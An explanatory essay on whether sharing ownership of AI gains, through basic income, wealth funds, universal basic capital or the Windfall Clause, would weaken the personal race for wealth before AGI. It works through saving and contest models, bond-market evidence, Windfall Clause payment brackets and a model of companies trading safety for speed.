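# Would sharing the ownership of AI end the personal race for position before AGI?

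## What is the race for position before AGI, and what is shared ownership supposed to do about it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people are now paid to do. Some people who expect it soon think it will make everyone's wealth and standing permanent. Once machines can do every job better and more cheaply, they think, owners will keep what they own and nobody else will be able to join them by working. This belief gives people a reason to secure their position before AGI arrives.

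Economists, AI companies and politicians have proposed forms of broad ownership, meaning any arrangement that gives a whole population a claim on the profits or shares of AI firms or of the wider economy. It is not obvious that giving everyone a share would make the race for position pointless, partly because the people racing do not all want the same thing.

### Why standings might freeze

Economists split a country's income into two parts. The labour share is what people earn as wages and salaries, and the capital share is what goes to the owners of companies, buildings, machines and other assets.

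So far, growth in capital has tended to help workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell compares capital to hammers and labor to the hands that swing them. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, an extra hammer is worth less and an extra hand is worth more. Likewise, when the rich accumulate capital, the return on each unit of it falls and wages rise. Trammell thinks this is why the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality grows without limit unless some shock interrupts it, was probably wrong about the past. He thinks Piketty is probably right about the future, because once machines can do the work without people, accumulating capital will no longer raise wages in this way.

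Any estimate of how far wages would then fall is a guess. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives roughly a one in three chance that human wages drop below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within a century. These are one author's estimates, and they cover only wages. People could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes a mild future in which new kinds of work replace old ones, and a harsh one in which machines make human expertise economically worthless. Autor and Thompson think the central problem in the harsh future is keeping democracy stable without a labour market that spreads income by giving most adults something to sell.

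A good salary is also, in the United States at least, a way into ownership. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) find that about 3% of Americans are in the top tenth by labour income, capital income and total income at once, a share that has risen since the early 1980s. In Mexico it is below 1%. Someone who planned to turn a high salary into assets over thirty years, but now expects high salaries to disappear, would want to do it in five.

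The AI writer Rudolf Laine has developed the belief into an argument that capital, meaning data centres, factories and software as well as the money that buys them, will matter more after AGI than before. He argues that money today is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX beat it soundly. Rich backers often cannot recognise talent, talent is scarce, and very gifted people tend to care about something other than pay. He expects AI to shrink all of these obstacles. Anyone who can afford the chips can run another copy of the best system, and the copy will do whatever dull work they want, so the same amount of money gets more done.

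Laine also expects people without money to lose their leverage. He thinks states came to educate and protect their populations partly because a strong state needed skilled workers, and because those workers could strike. If AI replaces those workers, states lose that incentive. Outsiders also lose most of the usual ways to rise, such as founding a company or making a scientific discovery. He expects politics to remain the most open route, since voters will probably still want human politicians. He doesn't expect anyone to reduce the inequality afterwards, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes almost every large past reduction in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse or plague rather than deliberate policy. So he thinks whoever holds significant capital when AI replaces labour will have a permanent advantage.

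Laine thinks governments might well pay a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, so he is not predicting hunger. He also works out how little generosity could cost the rich. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, then after 16 doublings of that wealth the gift would equal $500,000 for every person on Earth, and 16 doublings would not take long in an economy that doubles every few months. His best case is a much richer and much more static Norway. It troubles him that nobody there could change their place or affect the wider world, and money would not fix that. He says he would be sad if a reader responded by taking a job in quantitative finance, though he grants that the argument raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years. Critics dispute his claim that people's positions would be permanent.

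### People who say they are hurrying

People in Silicon Valley call this belief the "permanent underclass". In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) describes it as the theory that people have a limited time to build wealth, after which everyone stays in their current class. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder who dropped out of Stanford, told her that his peers feel this year is a human's "last chance to be a part of the innovation". Sheridan Clayborne, who works in AI start-ups, told the San Francisco Standard that "this is the last chance to build generational wealth", and Tim Higgins quoted the remark in a Wall Street Journal column republished by To Vima. According to *The Permanent Grind Class*, a first-hand essay from the same circles, the minimum for escape seems to be around $10 million. One friend of its author wanted $50 million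 so that his parents and siblings could each have a home.

This evidence is all anecdotal. Sun told Rory Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* that the phrase is in many ways a meme and hyperbole, and that she would not say most people in the Valley sincerely believe it. She also said that people in their twenties commonly give it as their reason for taking a job. She notes in her own essay that most economists and AI experts do not expect the scenario.

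The stated motive may also explain less about why people work so hard than it appears to. Young AI researchers can earn million-dollar salaries, which would attract ambitious people whatever they believed about AGI. *The Permanent Grind Class* suggests that belief in a race for position mainly gives obsessive people a better explanation for why they cannot stop. If that is right, a guaranteed share of the gains would remove the explanation, but they would still work eighty-hour weeks.

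### Scrambling and backing

At least two behaviours follow from the belief. One is the scramble for position, in which individuals put in effort and make sacrifices to gain wealth, jobs or connections before AGI arrives. For example, somebody might found a company this year because next year may be too late. Another is backing the controller, which means supporting whoever controls advanced AI in hope of a reward. The controller could be a company, a state, a person or an AI system.

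In practice the two overlap. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that people take lucrative AI jobs even when they find the work distasteful, because they see few other chances to make money in future. Sun likewise told Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers build a technology some of them think could kill everyone partly to secure their own futures. Researchers are scrambling if they join a laboratory for the pay and plan to leave with it, but they are backing the controller if they keep quiet about a danger, or help the laboratory beat a regulator, because they expect the winning laboratory to look after its own people.

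One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether the person would mind if a rival won. Someone with savings spread over the whole stock market would hardly care, but someone whose fortune is in one laboratory's shares would care a great deal, and so has both motives. The evidence for scrambling is thin, but it is better than the evidence for backing, which people have less reason to admit to.

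Scrambling mostly harms the scramblers, who spend effort and give up other things they might have done with those years. Backing harms everyone else, because it adds to the controller's power.

Both differ from the race between companies. Sun describes that race as market logic: if human-replacing AI is coming anyway, each firm wants to be the one that builds it and collects the valuation. The economist Zoë Hitzig told her that executives also cut jobs because other executives are doing so. Giving every citizen a share of every AI company could leave each company just as keen to beat the others. The personal race does feed the corporate one, since laboratories depend on a small pool of researchers. If fewer people were scrambling for position, hiring researchers would presumably become more expensive, but that side effect might not be large.

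### How a share could change someone's mind

If ten people compete for a pot of 100 that only one can win, the winner gets 100 and the other nine get nothing. If half the pot is divided equally before the contest, everyone gets 5 and the winner ends up with 55.

The floor, which is what a person receives even after losing the scramble, has risen from 0 to 5. That matters most to people who are afraid of destitution. The gap between winning and losing has also narrowed, from 100 to 50, because the contestable share (the part of the gains that goes to those who win the scramble) has halved. The floor can rise without the gap narrowing. If everyone received 5 from an outside source and the pot were left alone, the floor would again be 5, but the winner would have 105 and the gap would still be 100. People who were scrambling out of fear might then relax, but those scrambling for the prize would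 have as much to gain as before.

People also want positional goods, such as influence or a place at the top, whose value depends on having more of them than others do. An equal payment to everybody doesn't change the order of the ten, but it might change what they compete over. Higgins reports the idea that scarce things like art become the prize once money loses its meaning, and a San Francisco estate agent was already advising people on X to buy a house before the AI companies go public.

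A share could also make people less dependent on a patron, because someone with a secure income of their own has less need to please a laboratory, a ministry or a billionaire. This works only if the patron cannot cut off the income, which depends on who controls the assets that produce it.

### How much control citizens would get

Three terms recur in the proposals. Equity is ownership of a company, usually in the form of shares. A dividend is a payment that a company makes to its shareholders out of its profits. Dilution is the fall in an existing holder's percentage when a company issues new shares to somebody else: a citizens' fund with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns a tenth of it, and if the company sells another 100 shares to investors, the fund owns a twentieth. (The fund has not necessarily lost money, since the company now has the investors' cash. It has lost votes and a claim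 on future profits.)

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, line up the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives to citizens. From least to most:

- Philanthropy. The owners of the machines make regular gifts to everyone else, and keep each other to the habit. Citizens control nothing. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on this.
- Universal basic income. The state pays cash. Citizens can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the firms, and that is the extent of their hold on capital.
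- Sovereign wealth funds. The state owns shares and distributes the income. It can vote as a shareholder as well as legislate, and the dividends keep coming if a firm moves abroad. An AI wealth fund is a fund of this kind that holds shares in AI companies.
- Universal basic capital. Each person gets income-producing assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund, and with them the dividends and possibly the votes, without the state in between.
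- Universal basic capital with kill switches. Each citizen owns actual equipment and can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous; they include it to show where the line ends. Switching off a machine would do for its owner what a strike does for a worker.

Their list does not include the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI firm to give away part of any extremely large future profits. The clause would give citizens about as little control as philanthropy does, but the firm could not lawfully back out.

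The ordering is only approximate, as Trammell and Ho acknowledge. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over firms than millions of scattered small shareholders, and shares can come without votes. They also ask why the state should hand out capital when it could hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. They suggest that people may save too little or invest badly, that concentrated ownership may endanger everyone (so one person's stake also protects others), and that a large fund may manage money more cheaply. They are unsure whether a cash transfer would last once labour has lost its value.

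They deliberately leave the amount of national income the state redistributes out of their comparison, so it is mostly about dependence. A basic income and a capital grant that pay the same amount each year raise the income floor equally, but differ in who can stop the payment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have had something similar in mind. Higgins reports that Altman told a podcaster he had cooled on basic income because people need agency and a voice, and that a dividend alone is "not going to feel good".

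Hardly any of these proposals began as a way to calm people down. Trammell and Ho start from lost jobs and rising inequality. Nathan Gardels starts from the same problems in *Wages Vs. Wealth In The Coming AI Boom* and wants to move from bargaining over wages to sharing capital gains. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) recommends wider ownership for the same purpose. OpenAI's white paper of April 2026, which Sun discusses, offers a public wealth fund as a remedy for concentrated wealth and power. Sun comes closer to the calming claim when she tells Qureshi that public anger will keep finding an outlet until people feel credibly reassured that they will share in the growth. But she is talking about people outside the industry, who may never have thought of competing for a position in it.

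So the claim that sharing would end the personal race is separate from the claim that it would reduce inequality, and it needs its own evidence. Ending the race is harder, if only because people would have to expect the sharing before AGI arrives. A surprise tax the year after AGI could still cut inequality enormously, but it would do nothing about the race, because the people working eighty-hour weeks now would have had no reason to expect it.

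## How much would sharing the gains reduce the reward for scrambling?

Sharing can slow the race for position only if it makes winning less valuable to people who are competing now. The size of the effect depends on what fraction of the gains everyone shares and on how competitors respond to a smaller prize. Economists have models that help with both questions, although they built most of them for other purposes.

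### Saving to get ahead

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, asks what households would do today if their wealth when AGI arrived decided how much of the AI workforce they controlled afterwards. His term is "transformative AI", which amounts to AGI because it replaces all human labour in his model.

Before AGI arrives, households earn wages and decide each year how much to spend and how much to save. Nobody knows the year of arrival, though everyone agrees on the odds. When AGI comes, it takes over every job. The total amount of labour in the economy stays as it was, but the wages that people used to earn now go to whoever controls the AI doing their work. Productivity also starts to grow much faster. Each household then receives an amount of AI labour, l, that depends on its relative wealth:

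l = (k / K)^λ ÷ M

Here k is the household's capital when AGI arrives, K is the average household's capital, and the exponent λ (lambda) sets how much a household's wealth affects its allotment. M is the average of (k / K)^λ over all households, and dividing by it makes the allotments add up to the total.

If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. This is complete sharing, which Maresca illustrates with a government that gives each household one AI worker to replace its human one. If λ is 1, AI labour is proportional to wealth, so a household 10% richer than the average gets 10% more. At λ = 2 the same household gets about 21% more, and at λ = 4 about 46% more. As λ grows without limit, the richest get all of it. Maresca thinks λ may be well above 1, because the wealthiest may be best placed to gain control of AI systems. He leaves open whether they would do this by buying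 the systems or through politics.

He takes the odds of AGI's arrival from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, and the public forecasting site Metaculus. He assumes that productivity grows by 1.8% a year before AGI and 30% a year after it, and that capital earns 36% of income and loses 2.5% of its value to wear each year. He also assumes that people value next year's well-being at 99% of this year's and have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling someone's spending always adds the same amount to their well-being, whether they started with $10,000 or $10 million.

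These are the one-year interest rates in the first year after households start to expect AGI:

| λ | With Cotra's odds | With Metaculus's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no competition) | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% |

In the model, competition raises the interest rate from about 3% to between 10% and 16% when λ is 1. Capital earns the normal return and also gives its owner a bigger claim on AI labour. A bond doesn't add to that claim, so people will lend only if the interest makes up for the claim they forgo. Maresca calls this extra interest the strategic premium. It grows with the probability that AGI arrives next year, with λ, and with the value of the wages that AI labour will earn.

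Every household saves more for the same reason, so each ends up with the average amount of AI labour, as it would have if nobody had competed, but has given up years of spending. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Savings start at around 80% of everything the economy produces. Complete sharing, with λ at 0, ends the scramble in this model. Households instead spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later.

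Maresca admits that the savings rates are extreme, and the interest rates deserve the same caution. Everybody in the model believes the forecasters, whereas he expects most real households to pay little attention to AI. Everybody also starts with the same wealth, so the model cannot show the rich pulling further ahead or the poor giving up. The model takes the date of AGI as given, although a rush to invest in AI would probably bring it closer. It also fixes the supply of AI labour, which makes the contest zero-sum; if people could build more of it, they would have less reason to compete for it. Saving is the only way to scramble in the model, which leaves out options such as working longer hours or moving to San Francisco.

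### What bond markets suggest

If news of faster AI progress made people compete harder for capital, it should push interest rates up. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines yields on US government bonds (the yearly return from holding a bond until it matures) around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks after the release. The falls were clearest around the 17 releases where the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier. There was no statistically significant change around the other 13.

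The bond data show the opposite of what Maresca's 2025 model predicts. But they also contradict simpler models without competition, in which rates rise because people who expect to be rich later save less now. So the data do not show that the scramble is the part Maresca got wrong.

Maresca has since built a model with the opposite result. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract. Households in the newer model are unequal, and safe interest rates fall to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes his explanation that people who live on wages and cannot access risky investments save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", which drives the safe rate down. The extra return that shares pay over safe assets in the model rises from 6% to over 20%. Maresca says the two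 papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

Both models contain a kind of scramble. In the 2025 version, people bid against each other for capital. In the 2026 version, people who cannot buy shares build up safe savings while shareholders collect the gains. The 2026 version seems closer to the fear of a permanent underclass. Its wage earners suffer partly because they own nothing that rises in value with AI, which is a reason to hand out shares as well as cash.

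Yields could also fall without any scramble. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which AI makes wealthy households wealthier, and they save most of the gain because rich people save more. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares AI models that anyone can download with models that companies keep to themselves. Andrews and Farboodi report that he found yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's 2026 model better than his 2025 one, but other explanations are possible. Bond yields seem too imprecise a measure to show whether people are racing for position, let alone how they would react to a promise of sharing.

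### Sharing part of the AI workforce

Maresca compares complete sharing with none, but most proposals would share only part of the gains. His formula extends easily to that case, although the extension is not his. Suppose that society divides a fraction s of all AI labour equally and allots the rest by wealth. A household then receives

l = s + (1 − s) × (k / K)^λ ÷ M

The equal part does not depend on wealth, so saving more does not increase it. The reward for an extra dollar of wealth is therefore 1 − s times what it would be without sharing. With λ at 1, a household that is 10% richer than average gets 10% more AI labour than average if society shares nothing, 9.5% more if it shares 5%, and 5% more if it shares 50%. *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* describes a similar rule that Shmuel Nitzan proposed in 1991, under which a group divides part of a prize equally and the rest in proportion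 to its members' efforts.

A smaller reward for getting ahead need not change behaviour by the same proportion, as Maresca's results illustrate. Because all his households are alike, each ends up with the average amount of AI labour however much society shares. Sharing changes only the reward for an extra dollar, which depends on λ × (1 − s). So an economy with λ = 2 that shares half behaves like one with λ = 1 that shares nothing. With λ = 2 and the Metaculus odds, sharing half would lower the interest rate from 17.70% to 16.34%, compared with 3.07% without any competition. Halving the reward therefore removes only about 9% of the extra interest that competition causes. If λ is 4, sharing three quarters removes about 14%.

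That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a modest share would calm people down. The likely reason is that households in the model are already saving nearly all they can bear to. They save four fifths of the economy's output, so even with a weaker motive they would still save a great deal. Real people are nowhere near that limit, so they might respond more. Maresca gives no results for λ between 0 and 1, where a shared economy with λ = 1 would fall. If the curve bends there as it does above 1, sharing half would remove less than half of the extra interest.

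### Ten people competing for one prize

A simpler model gives a more hopeful answer. The economist Gordon Tullock studied contests in which people spend money or effort to win a prize, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spent. A raffle works the same way, since someone who buys 20 of the 100 tickets has a 20% chance of winning. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón works out how much each rival spends.

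Suppose the prize is worth V, one person spends G, and all the others together spend X. That person wins with probability G / (G + X). Spending one more dollar raises their expected winnings by V × X / (G + X)², and it is worth doing as long as this comes to more than a dollar. If n identical rivals all reason this way, each stops at

G = V(n − 1) / n²

With ten rivals and a prize of $10 million, each spends $900,000. This is the money value of everything they give up, including years of their lives. Corchón does not consider sharing part of the prize, but the effect is easy to work out, because sharing a fraction s leaves a smaller prize of (1 − s)V to fight over:

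| Part of the $10 million that the ten divide equally | Effort per person | Effort by all ten | Average net gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900,000 | $9 million | $100,000 |
| 5% | $855,000 | $8.55 million | $145,000 |
| 50% | $450,000 | $4.5 million | $550,000 |
| All | $0 | $0 | $1 million |

Effort falls in exact proportion to the part of the gains that people share. Sharing 5% reduces it by 5%, which hardly anyone would notice, and sharing half reduces it by half. The fall is larger than in Maresca's model because a dollar of effort always costs a dollar here, however much a person has already spent. *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests* shows that an organiser who wants identical rivals to try as hard as possible should usually give the whole pool to the winner, so an organiser who wants them to try less hard should divide it among them.

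The dollar amounts are only illustrative. How much rivals spend also depends on how much effort affects the result. In a version that Corchón describes, where luck matters more and effort matters half as much, each rival would spend $450,000 even with no sharing. People in such contests in the laboratory regularly spend more than the formula predicts.

AGI may also change how many people enter the contest. In Corchón's model, people can either compete for a prize or do ordinary productive work, and they keep entering the contest until competing pays no better than working. In the basic version, the number of competitors is the square root of the ratio of the prize to the pay from ordinary work. If the prize is $10 million and ordinary work pays $100,000, ten people compete. Sharing half the prize with everyone, whether or not they compete, cuts this to about seven. But if people also come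 to expect AI to halve the value of ordinary work, to $50,000, ten people compete again. Their total effort is still about half what it was, because the prize is smaller, but just as many people have given up other careers. So a sharing plan could work as intended while just as many people try to get into AI companies, because their alternatives look worse each year.

People may also compete harder when the prize shrinks. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (2018) shows that this can happen once the model allows for more general preferences. Hospitals and universities that compete for public money might do this when budgets fall, since each pound matters more to them when they have fewer. Equal sharing should avoid the problem if people trust it, because the money taken out of the contested pot returns to them as a guaranteed payment, leaving them no poorer. If they do not trust it,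 they will see only that the pot has shrunk, and an announcement meant to calm them could make them compete harder.

### What a floor does for frightened people

The contest above assumes that people care only about how much money they can expect on average. Most people care much more about avoiding poverty than about adding a tenth million to nine. Logarithmic utility is a simple way to model this.

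Suppose the winner of the scramble ends up with $10 million and a loser with $10,000. In terms of logarithmic utility, the gap between them is the natural logarithm of 10,000,000 / 10,000, or about 6.91. Now give both of them the same extra sum from an outside source. The gap in dollars stays the same, but the gap in utility changes:

- An extra $1,000 each leaves them with $10,001,000 and $11,000. The gap falls to about 6.81, a reduction of a little over 1%.
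- An extra $50,000 each leaves them with $10,050,000 and $60,000. The gap falls to about 5.12, a reduction of about 26%.

A large floor can weaken the motive to scramble even if nobody takes anything from the winner, but a small floor barely weakens it.

Sharing the prize reduces the winner's gain and also leaves the losers with more. If the ten rivals each start with $10,000 of savings and share 5% of the $10 million, everyone gets $50,000. That reduced effort by only 5% when people cared just about dollars, but it reduces the gap in utility between winning and losing by about 27%, leaving aside what they spend on competing. Sharing half reduces the gap by about 66%. For frightened people, the first few per cent of sharing narrow the gap far more than the same amount added later. The ten-person example overstates the effect for a whole population, which would have to divide the same 5% among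 many more people.

Partial sharing did little for Maresca's households, even though they also have logarithmic utility. They are identical and all end up equally well off, so a guaranteed minimum doesn't insure them against anything. Real people scrambling for position think they could end up with very little, so his model probably understates how much sharing would do for them.

However, the people who scramble may have less to fear than the example suggests. A software engineer who fails to get rich might still have $100,000, in which case an extra $50,000 reduces the gap by only about 9%. A floor helps most when people have little to fall back on, and many of those people were never candidates for a job at an AI laboratory, so it may reassure the public much more than it reassures researchers.

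A floor could even increase the scramble, because it makes competing easier to afford. Someone with $10,000 cannot easily leave a job to start a company, but with $60,000 they could live for a year while they tried. Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The power of money*, find that greater wealth makes effort less of a sacrifice for a contestant but also reduces the benefit of winning. The net effect depends heavily on whether the effort and the prize can be measured in money. If people work long hours to win money, extra wealth should make them work less, since they need the money less but value an hour of sleep as much as before. If they spend money to win something money cannot measure, such as access to powerful people, extra wealth should make them spend more. The race before AGI includes both kinds of behaviour, so a universal payment might reduce the number of engineers working nights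 while helping more people spend their way into influential circles.

### Rushing to escape the sharing, or to qualify for it

Everything so far assumes that sharing covers every way of winning, but a government is more likely to cover only some assets. Suppose it announces that in three years it will start to take half of all income from shares in AI companies and divide it equally among everyone, but will not touch income from land. Everyone will get the same payment, but an AI shareholder will keep only 50 cents of each dollar of income while a landowner will keep the whole dollar. People therefore have a reason to buy land before the rule starts. In general, if the government shares a fraction s of the income it covers, anyone who moves a dollar of income out of reach keeps an extra s dollars, so the gain from moving grows with the fraction shared. Land prices would rise until latecomers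 gained nothing from the move, so the profit would go to whoever moved first, and the sharing plan would have created a new scramble for position.

It is hard to predict which assets will matter. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that once AI can do all essential work, the physical capital it runs on, such as chips and robots, will be scarce, and its owners will eventually receive almost all income. If they are right, a plan to share the profits of today's AI laboratories might miss most of the gains, and anyone who moved from laboratory shares into data centres would escape it. They favour universal basic capital, or a basic income that governments fund by taxing capital in general. Their accounting supports the 1 − s rule, provided that the tax covers all capital. If capital earns all income and the state returns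 the whole tax in equal payments, a 50% tax halves the spread of incomes. But the accounting covers incomes after AGI, and they deliberately leave out people's preferences, so it cannot show how anyone would behave in the years before.

They also point out that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect the gains, since neither pays the local population. The s that matters to a competitor is a share of all the gains, so a small country that shares half of its domestic AI income might be sharing very little of the total.

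People might also rush to qualify for a share. In the ten-person example, sharing half the prize gives each person $500,000. An outsider would pay a lot to become the eleventh member, and the ten would pay to keep them out, since an eleventh member would cut each payment to about $455,000. The outsider would try to become a citizen if the share goes to citizens, or apply for a job at certain firms if it goes to their employees. A government could prevent some of this by basing eligibility on a past date and by covering all capital instead of a list of assets. Both measures would make the plan harder to pass, because more people would lose from it.

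Finally, people can compete over s itself. Corchón's examples of contests include lobbying, where each side spends money to pull a policy towards its own preference. Rivals who expect to win have good reason to lobby against sharing. Corchón shows that, in a contest between two people with equal costs, someone who values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as their opponent does better by fighting than by accepting an even chance without a fight. Having more people may not help the other side much. Corchón reports a result by the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray that when a group has to divide its prize among its members, the smaller group makes more effort in total, unless the cost of effort rises very steeply. Each citizen would gain a little from a higher s, while each large shareholder would lose a fortune. The shareholders would probably win on money and effort alone, though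 citizens also have votes, which the model ignores.

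## What is the Windfall Clause, and why would a company sign it?

The Windfall Clause is a company's promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Companies would sign it voluntarily, before anyone knew which of them would make a fortune, so it would avoid a political fight with large shareholders.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A firm could pay its shareholders as usual up to some very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above it among all of humanity. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) set out a version in a short paper, *The Windfall Clause*, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expanded into a full report of the same name. They dropped Bostrom's plan to give away everything above the ceiling, because they think a company should always be better off for earning more. Otherwise it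 would have a reason to stop at the ceiling, or to waste whatever it earned beyond it.

### What a company would owe

The amount depends on a company's profit before tax as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A fixed sum in dollars could become outdated, since AI might make the economy grow so fast that a trillion-dollar profit was nothing special. The illustrative brackets work like those of an income tax:

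| Profit as a percentage of gross world product | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe:

- nothing on the first $268 billion
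- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of the company's profit. If ten billion people shared it equally, each would get about $49.

The share of its total profits that a company would give away rises slowly as those profits grow. A company with profits equal to 20% of gross world product would give away 34% of them, and one with profits equal to the entire gross world product would give away 47%.

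In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one company whose profits passed the 0.1% line, the Saudi state oil company Aramco. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of gross world product, but Apple has since crossed the line. The International Monetary Fund put world output at about $117 trillion in 2025, which set the line at about $117 billion. Apple reported about $133 billion of pre-tax profit for its 2025 financial year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also crossed the line in 2025, with about $132 billion of profit after tax. If Apple had signed the clause, it would have owed 1% of the $16 billion above the line, or roughly $160 million. The 20% rate would have started at about $1.2 trillion, almost nine times Apple's profit.

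The 1% bracket is there partly because a company that had already made small payments would find it hard to tell a court later that it never meant the promise to be binding. The small payments would also give the organisations that hand out the money some practice.

O'Keefe and colleagues call these organisations distributors. Each would sign the contract with the company, receive the money and either spend it or pass it on. A distributor should use the money effectively, resist improper influence and be acceptable to both the public and the AI companies. The report sketches three possibilities: a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, a Windfall Trust and an AI for Good Fund. The 2019 paper suggests the money could pay for retraining, or for useful activities that no market pays for, such as community service. Distributors could also spend it in countries with no AI companies to tax.

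That list is broad and doesn't promise any particular person a payment. Someone deciding today whether to give up five years of their life to get rich could not count the clause toward their guaranteed minimum.

A company might also try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group. They also worry that a company might spend money unnecessarily to keep its profit down. An AI company may report little profit without trying to avoid payment, because it can spend nearly everything it earns on computing power. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A company could become extremely powerful this way long before it reported a profit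 large enough to share.

### Why directors might agree

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors could lawfully agree to the clause, even though they must act in the best interests of their company and the clause could require it to give away $488 billion a year. Under the business judgment rule, American courts usually defer to directors' decisions about spending, even when the benefit to the company is intangible or uncertain. Courts have upheld charitable gifts on the theory that they help the company. They also judge a decision by what directors could know when they made it, and when a company signs the clause, the expected cost of sharing an unlikely windfall is very small.

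The 2019 paper estimates that cost for a company that has a 1% chance of making the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, it puts the present value of the expected cost at about $649 million in 2010 dollars, though the same assumptions seem to give a figure closer to $1 billion. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away about $414 million in cash that year, also in 2010 dollars.

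Stock options, which let someone buy shares later at a price fixed now, offer a precedent. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Earlier that year investors had valued the whole company at $100 million. The grant was lawful, though it would have been absurd if the directors had known how much the options would earn.

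The argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance is 50% instead of 1%, the paper's cost estimate rises fifty-fold, to about $32 billion. Directors who think AGI is close would therefore find the clause expensive, and they run the companies whose promise matters most. Anthropic has more legal room to sign because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form lets directors weigh the public interest against the value of the shares. However, the form does not make them answerable to the public.

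A company could also gain from signing. O'Keefe and colleagues expect signing to earn it goodwill from customers and the researchers it wants to hire. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also think governments would be slower to seize or heavily tax a company that had promised to share its windfall. In the best case, other countries expecting a share would object if the company's own government tried to nationalise it.

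Governments could tax the windfall instead. The 2019 paper accepts that a tax might be better overall, but a clause needs only the agreement of individual companies, not a political majority. The paper also suggests that a clause could excuse a company from some payments if its tax and its pledge together became too large. Higher taxes on AI companies would then partly replace the pledge instead of adding to it.

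### A race in which losing hurts less

A company might also sign because the promise makes its rivals less reckless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this possibility using the model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016).

In the original model, several companies race to build transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. (This s is not the shared fraction s in the saving and contest models.) Precautions slow a company down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, every company gets nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and every other company gets 1 − e.

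Enmity (e) is how bad a company thinks a rival's victory would be, compared with a disaster. At e = 0 the company doesn't mind who wins. At e = 0.8 a rival's victory is 80% as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1 the two are equally bad.

Suppose the companies all know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second company by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the second company can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second company, while accepting defeat is worth (1 − e)s. It will accept defeat only if

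s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can still win with a safety level of Δ / e, where Δ is its lead, or with full safety if its lead is at least e. With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, which leaves a 62.5% chance of disaster.

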